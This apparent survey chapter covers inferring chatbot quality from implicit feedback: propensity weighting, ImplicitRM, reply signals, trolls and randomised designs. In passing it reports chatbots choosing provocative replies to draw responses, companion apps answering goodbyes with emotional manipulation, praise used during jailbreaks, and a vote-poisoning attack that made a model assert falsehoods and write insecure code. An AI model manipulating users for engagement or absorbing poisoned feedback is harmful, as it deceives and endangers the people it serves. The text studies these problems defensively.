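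In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 responses, users like half of the 500 coding answers and 90% of the 500 poems, or 70% overall. They react to 40% of the coding answers and 10% of the poems, whether or not they like them. The developer sees 200 reactions to code, 100 of them positive, and 50 reactions to poems, 45 of them positive. The raw positive share is 145/250 = 58%. Weighting each reaction by the inverse of the reaction rate for its topic gives the correct share, (100/0.4 + 45/0.1)/1,000 = 70%.

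This works because liking a response doesn't change the chance of reacting once the topic is known. Statisticians call such data missing at random. Very low propensities make the estimate unstable, because a single reaction with a propensity of 1% counts for a hundred responses.

The method fails when whether users stay silent depends directly on whether they were satisfied. Suppose the 1,000 responses in the earlier example all concern the same topic and went to similar users. The developer's best estimate of the propensity is then 19.6% for every response. Praise and complaints all get the same weight of about 5.1, so the weighted estimate stays at 33%. The right weights would depend on whether each response was good, which is what the developer wants to find out.

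Better modelling of the same logs can't solve this. Imagine a second chatbot with only 200 good responses in 1,000. Its good responses draw praise 30% of the time and complaints 2% of the time, and its bad ones draw praise 0.5% of the time and complaints 16% of the time. This chatbot also gets 64 instances of praise, 132 complaints and 804 silences. Silence mostly means satisfaction for the first chatbot, but for the second it mostly means that users have given up. Any method that uses only these counts must give the same answer for both chatbots, so it will be wrong about at least one.

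### When the only visible signal is positive

The problem is even harder with actions such as copying an answer, because there are no visible negative examples. Machine-learning researchers call such data positive and unlabelled.

Ordinary weighting can't correct the negatives here, because none of them has a label to weight. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, adapt weighting to this problem. If users copy 20% of the answers they like, the method counts each copied answer as five liked ones and subtracts the other four from the uncopied answers. With 120 copies among 1,000 responses, it estimates that users liked 600. But if a developer wrongly sets this propensity at 40%, the estimate is 300.

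Copies alone aren't enough to estimate the propensity. A copy rate of 12% fits users who like 60% of responses and copy a fifth of those, users who like 20% and copy three-fifths, and users who like only 12% and copy every one. Bekker and Davis (2018) note in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* that a model of the last kind explains the data perfectly without being the right one.

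Researchers get around this with extra assumptions. Bekker and colleagues assume that the propensity depends on fewer features than the preference does. If the propensity depended only on the topic, for example, a developer could estimate one propensity per topic, provided that each topic contains some responses that users are practically certain to like. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) proves that the data determine both quantities if each follows a logistic curve with different parameters. The estimates then depend on the assumed shape of the curves, which a developer rarely has independent grounds for choosing.

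### ImplicitRM and its four groups

Wang and colleagues build on their equation for copied responses, $Y = Y^* \cdot T$, with ImplicitRM, a method for training a reward model on copy data. It divides responses into four groups by whether the user liked the response and whether the user was "active", meaning they would copy a response they liked. Only active users who like the response copy it, so the other three groups look identical in the logs.

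The method estimates how likely each uncopied response is to belong to each of the three groups. Let $p$ be the estimated probability that the user likes the response and $t$ the estimated probability that they are active. Leaving out a tiny constant that Wang and colleagues add for numerical stability, the probabilities for an uncopied response are

$$P(\text{liked, passive}) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}, \qquad P(\text{disliked, active}) = \frac{(1-p)t}{1-pt},$$

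$$P(\text{disliked, passive}) = \frac{(1-p)(1-t)}{1-pt}.$$

If users like 60% of responses, the same silence means different things depending on how many users are active:

| Group, given no copy | 20% of users active | 80% of users active |
|---|---|---|
| Liked, passive | 55% | 23% |
| Disliked, active | 9% | 62% |
| Disliked, passive | 36% | 15% |

If users rarely copy anything, the fact that a user didn't copy a response lowers the estimated probability that they liked it only from 60% to 55%. If most users copy what they like, it lowers that probability from 60% to 23%.

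ImplicitRM learns $p$ and $t$ together. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and two small networks on top of it estimate $p$ and $t$. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The networks estimate $p$ and $t$ for a batch of responses.
2. The formulas turn these estimates into probabilities for the four groups. A copied response belongs to the liked, active group with certainty.
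3. The method holds the group probabilities fixed and treats them as if they were labels.
4. The preference network moves towards the combined probability of the two liked groups, and the propensity network towards that of the two active groups.

After training, the preference network serves as the reward model.

### How well ImplicitRM works

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of responses that people or language models had already rated. They converted the ratings to "liked" or "disliked" labels, hid many of the "liked" labels to imitate users who don't copy, and measured how well each method recovered the original labels. The table shows $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average.

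| Dataset | Treating every uncopied response as disliked | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM has a large gain over treating silence as dislike, but several older methods achieve most of that gain, and some had a lower average absolute error than ImplicitRM on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The gain is larger when more feedback is missing. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's advantage over the simplest method was about 0.65 when a tenth of the liked responses had a visible label, and about 0.10 when nine-tenths did.

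The team also used the reward models to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. On the HarmBench safety test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 92.6% with ImplicitRM, 90.6% with the best competing method and 83.8% with the simplest one.

Wang and colleagues describe their training objective as unbiased, but their proof assumes that the estimated group probabilities already equal the true ones. Those probabilities depend on $p$, which the method is supposed to learn, so the proof doesn't show that training will find $p$.

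A short calculation shows that it may not. Take a set of responses that look alike to the model, and let users copy a share $c$ of them. The new target for the preference network is

$$p_{\text{new}} = c + (1-c)\,\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}.$$

If $pt = c$, this simplifies to $p_{\text{new}} = p$, and the propensity doesn't change either. With a copy rate of 12%, training can stop at a preference of 60% and a propensity of 20%, or just as well at a preference of 20% and a propensity of 60%. The formulas are symmetrical, so they don't determine which network represents liking and which represents acting. If both networks start with equal estimates, they receive equal targets and stay equal, and each settles at $\sqrt{0.12}$, or about 35%.

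With real data, the networks can use information from responses that look different, which may be enough to move them towards a good solution, but the experiments give little evidence that this would happen with real users. Wang and colleagues say they hid positive labels at random in their simulation, which gives every liked response the same chance of a visible copy. Real users copy factual answers far more than open-ended chat, and this difference was the main reason for developing the method. The proof also assumes that whether a user acts on a given response is unrelated to whether they like it, but the simulation makes the chance of acting depend on the true label.

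The same assumption would rule out extending the method directly to written replies, because dissatisfied users are often more likely to reply than satisfied ones. For copies, a sensible precaution is to give the propensity network only a few features, such as the topic and the device, and to check its estimates against a sample of users who were asked whether they liked the response.

### Training a chatbot on whether users reply

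An older approach counts a reply as a good sign and doesn't estimate anything about silent users. It has some appeal for social chatbots, whose purpose is to keep a conversation going. In *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018) used Alexa Prize conversations to train a model that picks the best of several candidate responses. With equal amounts of data, a version trained on ratings did slightly better than one trained on conversation length. But the length version could also train on conversations that users never rated, and with this extra data it did better than the ratings version, at 87%.

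That test was fairly easy because the model had to distinguish an explicitly praised response from one picked at random from other conversations, which would usually have been irrelevant. Conversation length is also an ambiguous signal. In the same project's data, longer conversations contained more positive remarks (a correlation of 0.67) and more negative ones (0.49), as one would expect when people have more time to make both.

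Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, ran a more demanding experiment with BlenderBot, Meta's public social chatbot. They had 3.1 million messages from the bot and as many from users, collected between August 2022 and January 2023. For each of several signals, they labelled a bot message good or bad according to the user's next turn. One signal was whether the user replied at all. Others required a reply of a certain length, or one that a classifier labelled positive or joyful.

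The researchers trained a separate model to predict each label from the conversation so far and the chatbot's message. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate responses, and the model picked the one with the highest predicted score. Five crowdworkers compared each chosen response with BlenderBot's ordinary one, looking for a sensible, engaging and friendly response. GPT-3.5 classified the responses for side effects, and its classifications matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

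| Signal used to choose the response | Lead over ordinary response (points) | Seeks information | Off-topic | Insincere | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | | 32.5% | 11.5% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| None (most probable candidate) | +3.0 | 43.0% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 47.5% | 16.0% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 46.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
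| Reply of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 56.0% | 13.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| 5 words or more, not negative | +8.5 | 60.0% | 14.5% | 21.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| 5 words or more, positive | +6.5 | 41.0% | 11.0% | 20.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| 5 words or more, joyful | +9.5 | 49.0% | 12.0% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The lead is the share of comparisons that the new response won minus the share it lost. People didn't like responses better when they were chosen to get a reply, and the share that were controversial rose from 17% to 24.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to provoke users into answering. Selecting for long replies produced the largest lead but also more unfriendly responses. Selecting for joy halved the number of controversial responses, though they warn that such a chatbot might avoid serious subjects that users want to discuss.

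The results in the table are less certain than they look. The "user replied" result comes from 100 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 16 points either way. The team collected another 100 comparisons only for the signals that looked more promising. It reports the leads for long replies and for joy as significant at the 5% level. For joy, however, the published shares give a two-sided p-value of about 0.09, so the test was probably one-sided. The rise in controversial responses is also borderline (p is about 0.06, treating the two sets of responses as independent), while the fall in controversial responses with joy is clearer (p is about 0.01).

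Even so, the experiment does not support using replies as a measure of quality, and there is good reason to expect that measure to fail outside social chat. Labels based on replies would mark a response good if the user wrote back "no, that's wrong", and bad if the user got a working formula and went back to the spreadsheet without replying.

### Measuring silent churn

A developer can't infer satisfaction from silence, but can collect other information about silent users, most directly by surveying a random sample of them. The developer should draw the sample from all responses or all departures, because a survey that appears only when users click a feedback button misses those who stay silent. The sampling rate can be tiny, as Park, Yuan and colleagues surveyed users after only 0.01% of eligible requests and still collected 1.3 million answers.

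In the example with 804 silent users, if a developer asked 100 of them at random and all answered, the estimated good share would be about 59%, with a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, assuming that users can judge the responses correctly. In practice many won't answer (surveys after crisis counselling also have low response rates). If 35% of the silent users gave no clear answer, as in the Alexa sample, the range with no assumption about them would be 28 points wide, down from 80. A developer can narrow it further by trying harder to reach a random subset of those who didn't answer.

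Developers can observe whether users return, even users who never react to anything, as long as they have accounts or some other reliable identifier. A drop below a user's usual frequency is more informative than a single absence, because someone with one question about a parking fine has no reason to come back. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites an earlier finding that a single failure to make progress came just before about 45% of long-term departures from a chatbot, and three or fewer came before 90%. Many users evidently leave after only a few failures, though the order of events doesn't prove that the failures drove them away.

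To find out whether a version of the chatbot causes people to leave, the developer should assign users to versions at random and compare how many return. The count must include everyone assigned, even those who left after one message. If 40% of users normally return within a week, detecting a change of one percentage point with 80% probability takes about 38,000 users per version.

Microsoft's experience suggests that a developer could use a fast measure for everyday decisions and check it regularly against return visits. Hwang and colleagues compared their estimate of successful searches, a fast measure, with the number of sessions per user in 12 randomised experiments in which sessions per user had clearly changed. The two measures moved in the same direction in seven experiments and disagreed in one, while the estimate showed no clear change in the other four. Across about 4,000 other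 experiments, the estimate detected a difference 2.5 times as often as sessions per user did. A fast measure has to work equally well in both versions being compared, so Microsoft doesn't use its estimate when a new design changes what the system can record about scrolling or viewing.

Retention is also an imperfect measure of response quality. De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that companion apps could keep users talking longer by answering a goodbye with emotional manipulation. A version with more return visits should therefore also pass a separate check of its responses.

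Sometimes a developer can't randomise, for instance because they don't want to answer harmful requests just to see who stays. Kireyev instead uses the chatbots' own randomness, since the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. The study compares how often users in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M send another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the content of the prompt and how risky it looks. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other 6 showed no clear effect.

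One of those six, GPT-3.5 on risky prompts, had an estimate of 8 points in the opposite direction, though with a very wide margin of error. Kireyev traces it to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request, which is another case where continuing doesn't mean satisfaction. The method assumes that the prompt's measured content captures everything that affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user leaves. It also measures only whether users left the conversation, and some may have come back the next day.

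Simulated users are a poor substitute for any of these measurements. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared a language model playing a customer with the real customers in 374 sales conversations. The simulation almost perfectly matched the customers who eventually bought something. Among those who didn't buy, the real customers expressed resistance 25.1% of the time and the simulated ones only 13.5%. The share still weighing up the purchase was 21.9% for real customers and 40.1% for simulated ones. The simulated customer kept talking at points where a real one wrote "busy" or "no thanks" and stopped replying.

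## Finding trolls and users who reward bad behaviour

Users who do react can also mislead the developer. Some are trolls, who give hostile, careless or deliberately false feedback. Others are sincere but praise responses that the chatbot should never have given. The developer can't tell these users apart from a single "Great answer", but their reactions differ over many messages.

| User | Pattern over many reactions | Remedy |
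|---|---|---|
| Lies about quality | Praises bad responses and objects to good ones, often on one subject | Give their labels little weight and limit how many count |
| Answers at random | Reactions unrelated to quality | Give their labels less weight |
| Provokes the chatbot for fun | Hostile or absurd messages, but often genuine feedback | Judge the feedback separately from the manners |
| Sincerely praises bad behaviour | Praise that follows harmful requests | Judge the request instead of the user |

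### Sincere praise for harmful answers

Liu and colleagues used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of 6,000 prompts. In both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, prompts whose responses drew praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. The true difference may be larger, because their labeller often mislabels other messages as praise. In the examples they read, users tended to praise the model for answering requests it should have refused.

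A user who gets forbidden instructions and writes "perfect" may be sincerely satisfied, but a competent reader would say that the chatbot should have refused. Praise in the middle of a jailbreak can instead be part of the attempt. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, some users praised the model to encourage it to go further with a harmful task.

A search for dishonest users won't find these people. The developer should flag harmful requests with a separate classifier and discard any praise for complying with them, just as it should adjust for complaints about correct refusals. The same people's reactions to a spreadsheet formula may be as useful as anyone else's, so the developer can keep them.

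### The SafetyMix experiments

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways of filtering out trolls. They built a benchmark called SafetyMix, in which simulated users supply messages and label each one safe or unsafe. A small model then learns from these labels to recognise unsafe messages. The messages came from a pool of 30,000 that crowdworkers had written. Half were ordinary and half were deliberately hard to classify, such as an insult without any rude words. The researchers knew the correct labels, so they could corrupt some of them in a controlled way. They defined seven types of user:

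| Type | Messages supplied | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Correct |
| Troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | 80% reversed |
| Master troll | Hard, safe and unsafe | 80% reversed |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | 80% random |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and hard, safe and unsafe | All "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and hard, safe and unsafe | All "unsafe" |
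| Gaslight troll | Hard, unsafe only | All "safe" |

Each experiment mixed helpers with an equal number of one type of troll. A training set had 200 messages, about ten per user, so it represented only about 20 users.

The main filters all start by looking for suspicious labels, which are labels that disagree with a model's prediction. To get these predictions, the researchers split the training data into parts. For each part, they trained a model on all the other parts and used it to predict the labels in that part.

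- Per-example removal deletes every suspicious label.
- Per-user removal deletes all of a user's labels if too many of them are suspicious.
- Per-user plus per-example removal deletes the worst users entirely, then deletes the suspicious labels of everyone else.
- Soft per-user removal scores each label partly on the same user's other labels, and deletes those with low scores.

The score in the last method is

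$$\text{score}(x_i) = \alpha f(x_i) + (1-\alpha)\, g(U(x_i) \setminus x_i), \qquad f(x_i) = y_i p_i + (1-y_i)(1-p_i).$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the user labelled message $x_i$ unsafe and 0 if they labelled it safe, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that it is unsafe. So $f$ is the probability that the model assigns to the user's own label, and $g$ is the average of $f$ over that user's other labels. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and two users each submit a label that the model gives a probability of 40%. If the first user's other labels average 90% and the second user's average 30%, the two labels score 65% and 35%. A threshold of 50% keeps the first label and deletes the second, whereas per-example removal would delete both.

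(Setting $\alpha$ to 1 in this formula gives per-example filtering, although the text of the paper gives the value as 0. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, describe a slightly different formula in which 0 would be right, so anyone who reuses the method should check the code.)

The next table shows the trained model's error rate, averaged over safe and unsafe messages. Guessing would give 50%.

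| Half of the users are | No filter | Per-example | Per-user | Per-user plus per-example | Soft per-user | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers (no trolls) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
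| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

With ordinary trolls, the combined filter cut the error from 31% to 12%, not far from the 8% that perfect removal would give. Deleting whole users worked less well, partly because trolls also supply some correct labels. The combined filter caught 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of the labels it removed were correct. In a real product, many of those correct labels would come from honest users.

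### Why filtering gaslight trolls backfires

With gaslight trolls, the combined filter raised the error from 21% to 28%. The filters treat a label as suspect when it differs from a model's prediction, but the model has learned from the same data. Gaslight trolls supply hard unsafe messages and mark them all safe, while the helpers supply no hard messages. The data therefore has no correct labels for these messages, and the model learns to predict the trolls' labels.

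Per-example removal caught only 12% of the false labels here, and 71% of the labels it removed were correct. Many of those correct labels were probably helpers' "unsafe" labels, which were already scarce, so removing them left even less evidence of what unsafe text looks like. Averaging over a user's labels doesn't help when the model is wrong about all of them in the same way.

Per-user removal deleted only false labels and caught 63% of them, yet the error rose to 38%. This may be because the researchers decided when to stop training using a set of only 24 messages, which also contained troll labels. A model that called unsafe text safe could have scored well on that set. A developer should therefore test the trained model on clean labels, even if the filter seems accurate.

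Jailbreakers in chat logs may cause the same problem. Most people who write harmful requests want an answer, so nearly all the praise on such requests is for compliance. A filter that relies on a reward model trained on this praise would keep the praise and might delete the few honest objections. The developer needs some correct labels from another source, such as trained reviewers' judgments of responses to harmful requests.

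### Rude users on BlenderBot 3

Ju and colleagues also used real conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's social chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate (about 13% of all messages). The other poor messages were mostly off topic or nonsensical, or ignored what the chatbot had said. In a sample of 527 messages, the soft per-user method detected poor messages better than judging each message alone.

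However, a rude message isn't the same as false feedback. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from 227,637 BlenderBot 3 conversations in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and 26% of conversations met that definition. Crowdworkers then judged samples of the chatbot's messages. The table shows how many they rated good.

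| User's feedback on the message | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Disliked as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

Likes were somewhat less informative in adversarial conversations. A liked message was 4 points more likely to be good than one without feedback, compared with 7 points in standard conversations. But messages disliked for being off topic were 41 points less likely to be good, close to the 46 points in standard conversations. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations is genuine.

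Removing the people who provoke the chatbot would also remove many of its worst failures. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the chatbot's messages in adversarial conversations to be inappropriate, compared with 0.59% in standard ones. Adversarial conversations contained about 60% of all its inappropriate messages.

Filtering users also improved the reward model only slightly. It classified 80.7% of test messages correctly when trained on the raw thumbs ratings, and 82.0% after per-user filtering. A model trained on crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8% with less than a quarter as many labels, though the test favours that model because human annotators also labelled the test messages. Even so, trolls seem to explain only a small part of what was wrong with the users' feedback, unless the filter missed most of them.

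### Careless users

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses a simple model of a careless rater, who pays attention with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. If an attentive rater would choose the better of two responses with probability $p$, the observed probability is

$$\eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}.$$

If $p$ is 80% and users pay attention 60% of the time, the better response wins 68% of the time. It still leads, but by a smaller margin, so carelessness mostly adds noise unless people are less attentive on some topics than on others.

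A single careless rating is hard to recognise. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, asked four committed students to rate responses to open-ended questions, with clear instructions and no time limit. The students' agreement never exceeded a kappa of 0.28, so a filter based on disagreement would have flagged careful raters. The paper suggests comparing each user's overall ranking of the models instead, because people who disagree about single responses tend to agree more about which models are better.

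*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a test that combines evidence over many votes. For each vote, it calculates a p-value, $p_i$, from earlier votes on the same two models. A low value means that the vote is unusual. After $j$ votes it computes

$$M_j = -2 \sum_{i=1}^{j} \ln p_i$$

and flags the user if the total is higher than chance would plausibly produce. In a trial at the stricter of two settings, the test flagged 13 of 25 users who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts, and 1 of 25 normal users. It missed people who behaved abnormally only some of the time. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers to scientific questions, uses the same test. A developer could adapt it to next-turn reactions by comparing each reaction with other users' reactions to the same chatbot version on the same topic.

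These results look better than they would in a product where trolls are rare. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 users are trolls. At the same rates, the test would flag about 10 of the 20 trolls and 39 of the 980 normal users, so four out of five flagged users would be innocent. (The rate for normal users is very uncertain because it comes from a single person.)

Users wrongly flagged by a filter may also differ from other users in important ways. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports that most spammers on crowdsourcing sites label much like good annotators, and that those a filter can reliably identify tend to follow a fixed pattern. Filters that look for unusual labels can instead remove people with minority opinions. Most methods in the study worked best when they removed very few people.

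### Deliberate manipulation

A dishonest user with a goal can do more damage than a careless one, because all of their feedback pushes the model in the same direction. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the responses. The attacker supplied 10% of the 2,000 examples used to train a small open model. In multiple-choice questions about invented creatures, the model chose the false claim as much as 65% of the time, up from 5%. It mostly ignored the invented facts in open-ended questions, but it wrote insecure code in 60% of its solutions to programming tasks. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only such tests would have missed the attack.

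Ordinary feedback did little to weaken the effect of the false examples. With 100 false examples about financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary examples don't cancel the false ones because they concern other subjects. The number of false examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. A developer should therefore limit how many labels one user can contribute on a subject, and shouldn't rely on a large dataset for protection. The experiment used votes, but written praise would have the same effect once a developer turned it into labels.

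Research on public leaderboards recommends similar limits. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) suggests basing a limit on ordinary users' activity, for example the median, and looking for people who favour one model unusually often. But attackers can vary their behaviour or use several addresses, and *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) concludes that thorough protection is difficult.

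In principle, a consistent liar is useful, since the developer can reverse everything they report. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and model their choices as

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k (R_i - R_j)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Reliable raters end up with positive trust and random ones with trust near zero. Liars end up with negative trust, which reverses their choices. But changing the sign of every trust value and every reward gives exactly the same probabilities, so the choices alone can't show which side is lying. The method in effect sides with the majority. In simulations with ten raters, it found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered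 liars, and the wrong one when liars outnumbered them. Raters who lied only some of the time received little weight and were not reversed.

All of this feedback was simulated, and none of it concerned chatbots. Reversing labels seems too risky for chat logs. If a user labelled a liar is actually an expert who notices errors that other users miss, the method would count every justified complaint as praise.

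### Scoring users and reducing their weight

The developer should score users by how often their reactions match an independent judgment of the response, using cases where quality is clear, such as code that passes or fails its tests. A high complaint rate isn't enough to identify a troll, because the user may be getting bad responses.

Scoring a user takes a fair number of reactions. Flagging anyone who matches the judgment in six or fewer of ten cases would catch 83% of people who react at random and wrongly flag only 1% of those who normally match it 90% of the time. But it would also flag 22% of people who match it 75% of the time, who may just have unusual tastes or ask harder questions. If 18% of follow-ups express an opinion, as in WildChat, collecting ten opinions takes about 55 follow-ups, far more than public logs usually contain from one person.

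Raters' scores should also allow for how hard their cases were to judge. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability together with the correct answers, so that it doesn't penalise people who were given ambiguous cases. Such methods usually need several people to label the same response, which rarely happens in chat. *Users as Annotators* (2025) avoids this requirement by using a difference between the two models that generate the responses.

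The next step is to reduce the weight of doubtful labels before excluding anyone. *RE-PO* (2025) does this by estimating the probability that each label is correct. Applied to a complaint, the calculation is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)},$$

where $p$ is the reward model's probability that the response is bad and $\eta$ is now the user's reliability. If the reward model puts the probability at 20%, a complaint from a user with 90% reliability raises it to 69%. With 60% reliability it rises only to 27%, and with 50% it doesn't change. A reliable critic can therefore still overrule the model.

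RE-PO then sets each person's reliability to the average of these probabilities and repeats the process. As with gaslight trolls, the danger is that someone who often disagrees with a mistaken model will lose influence. Basing part of the reliability score on trusted labels reduces that risk. Excluding users completely makes sense only in obvious cases, such as automated accounts or people who send the same reaction to everything.

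### Auditing who is removed

A classifier may mistake blunt users and second-language speakers for trolls because of their style. Critics with good reason can also look like trolls, because they disagree with the model when it is wrong. BlenderBot 3's rule for adversarial conversations could mislabel well-meaning users too, since a single flagged message was enough to make a conversation of fewer than 20 messages count as adversarial.

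The developer should draw a random sample of the users whom the filter removed or gave very little weight, and mix it with a sample of other users. Reviewers who don't know which group a user belongs to can read the conversations and decide whether each complaint was fair. The samples should include enough people from each language and dialect to compare how often the filter penalises fair complaints. Suppose it penalises 10% of the fair complaints from second-language speakers and 2% of those from native speakers. The chatbot will learn less from the second-language speakers' problems, even if the filter improves average accuracy.

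If the reviewers find that many of the penalised complaints were fair, the developer should loosen the filter and restore those labels. Restoring them requires the original reactions, so the filter should store its weights separately and delete nothing.

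## Designing comparisons that isolate the response

A complaint counts against a response only if the same user, at the same moment, would have reacted better to a different response. Nobody can observe both reactions, because a user who has read one spreadsheet formula can't forget it and react afresh to another. Developers therefore have to compare reactions from different occasions, and the reliability of the comparison depends on how closely those occasions match.

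### What each design holds fixed

The table ranks four designs from the strongest to the weakest.

| Design | What it holds fixed | What can still differ | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of responses | User, mood, prompt and earlier turns, on average | Chance differences only | The versions available, the probability of each, the one served, and every response, including those with no reply |
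| Comparison within a prompt | Topic, task and wording | Who asked, their mood, and the earlier conversation | The full prompt and earlier turns, the version, and why the system chose it |
| Comparison within a user | Temperament, style and lasting tastes | Mood, task and turn | A stable user ID, the time, the version, the topic and the turn number |
| Statistical adjustment of logs | Only what the developer measured | Everything else | Whatever influenced both the choice of response and the reaction, recorded before the response |

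Comparing responses within a prompt ranks above comparing them within a user because differences in how strictly people rate seem to explain only a small part of the variation in ratings (about 8% in the clinical vignettes study). A few very demanding users might reverse that order for some products. The two designs also work well together, for example when a developer randomises responses within each user.

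Comparing responses to the same prompt requires many users who send nearly the same request. The "regenerate" button gives one user two responses to one prompt, but this comparison can be biased because the user has often just rejected the first response and is already dissatisfied when the second arrives. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard randomly assigning prompts and responses to a representative group of people as the gold standard. That works for paid raters, but a next-turn reaction has to come from the person who wrote the prompt, so in a live product the developer can randomise only the response.

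Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so ordinary logs can sometimes be analyzed like an experiment. Suppose the old version gives short answers 80% of the time and long ones 20% of the time, whatever the question, and users complain about 10% of the short answers and 20% of the long ones. The overall complaint rate is 12%. To predict the rate for a new version that gives each kind half the time, the developer weights each reaction by the new probability of that kind of answer divided by the old one. Short answers get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and long ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the predicted rate is 15%. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) gives the general formula and warns that violated assumptions may go unnoticed in chat, where the stakes are often lower than in medicine. The calculation needs the old version's probabilities, so the system should log them when it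 responds.

### Randomising users, conversations or turns

If a developer assigns each user to a version at random, the test measures the effect of using one version instead of the other. That is the right comparison before a launch, but only the first response goes to comparable users under both versions. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) illustrates this with a chatbot that researchers have instructed to be rude. A therapist who talks to it steers the conversation back to civility, while an internet troll insults it and the exchange escalates. Both start with the same chatbot and opening message, but a few turns later they are reacting to very different messages that they helped bring about, so comparing reactions to rude and polite messages at that point would partly compare trolls with therapists.

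A better chatbot can even look worse in such a test, because its users may go on to make harder requests. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which users ask an old and a new model for a routine email. Both models write a usable email 90% of the time, but the new model's email is excellent 80% of the time and the old model's only 10%. Users who get an excellent email return with a difficult request, such as explaining a concern about their team's direction. Users who get a merely usable email make another routine request, and those who get an unusable one leave. The new model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the old one on 30%, and they do equally well on routine requests.

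In the second turn, the new model's success rate is 72.2%, lower than the old model's 83.3%, because 80 of its 90 requests are difficult, compared with 10 of the old model's 90. On the old model's requests, the new model would have scored 87.8%, which is 4.4 points better than the old model, but getting harder requests lowered its success rate by 15.6 points. The earlier example of casual and coding chats had a similar reversal, but here the responses changed the mix of requests. Li therefore recommends reporting that mix as well as the success rates.

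Fresh and Shin suggest isolating a later response by taking the conversation as it stands at a given turn and choosing the next message at random. The result applies only to the kinds of turn where the developer randomised the message. Health researchers call a similar design a micro-randomised trial. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015) describes it for phone apps that encourage people to walk. The app may randomise each person hundreds or thousands of times, and the main outcome is what they do soon afterwards, such as within the next hour. Next-turn reactions suit this design because they come quickly.

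*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) used the design in a psychotherapy class. After each practice session with an AI, the system gave the student one of four conditions, each with a 25% chance regardless of what had come before. Students chose when to practise, much as chatbot users choose when to write, so some were randomised far more often than others.

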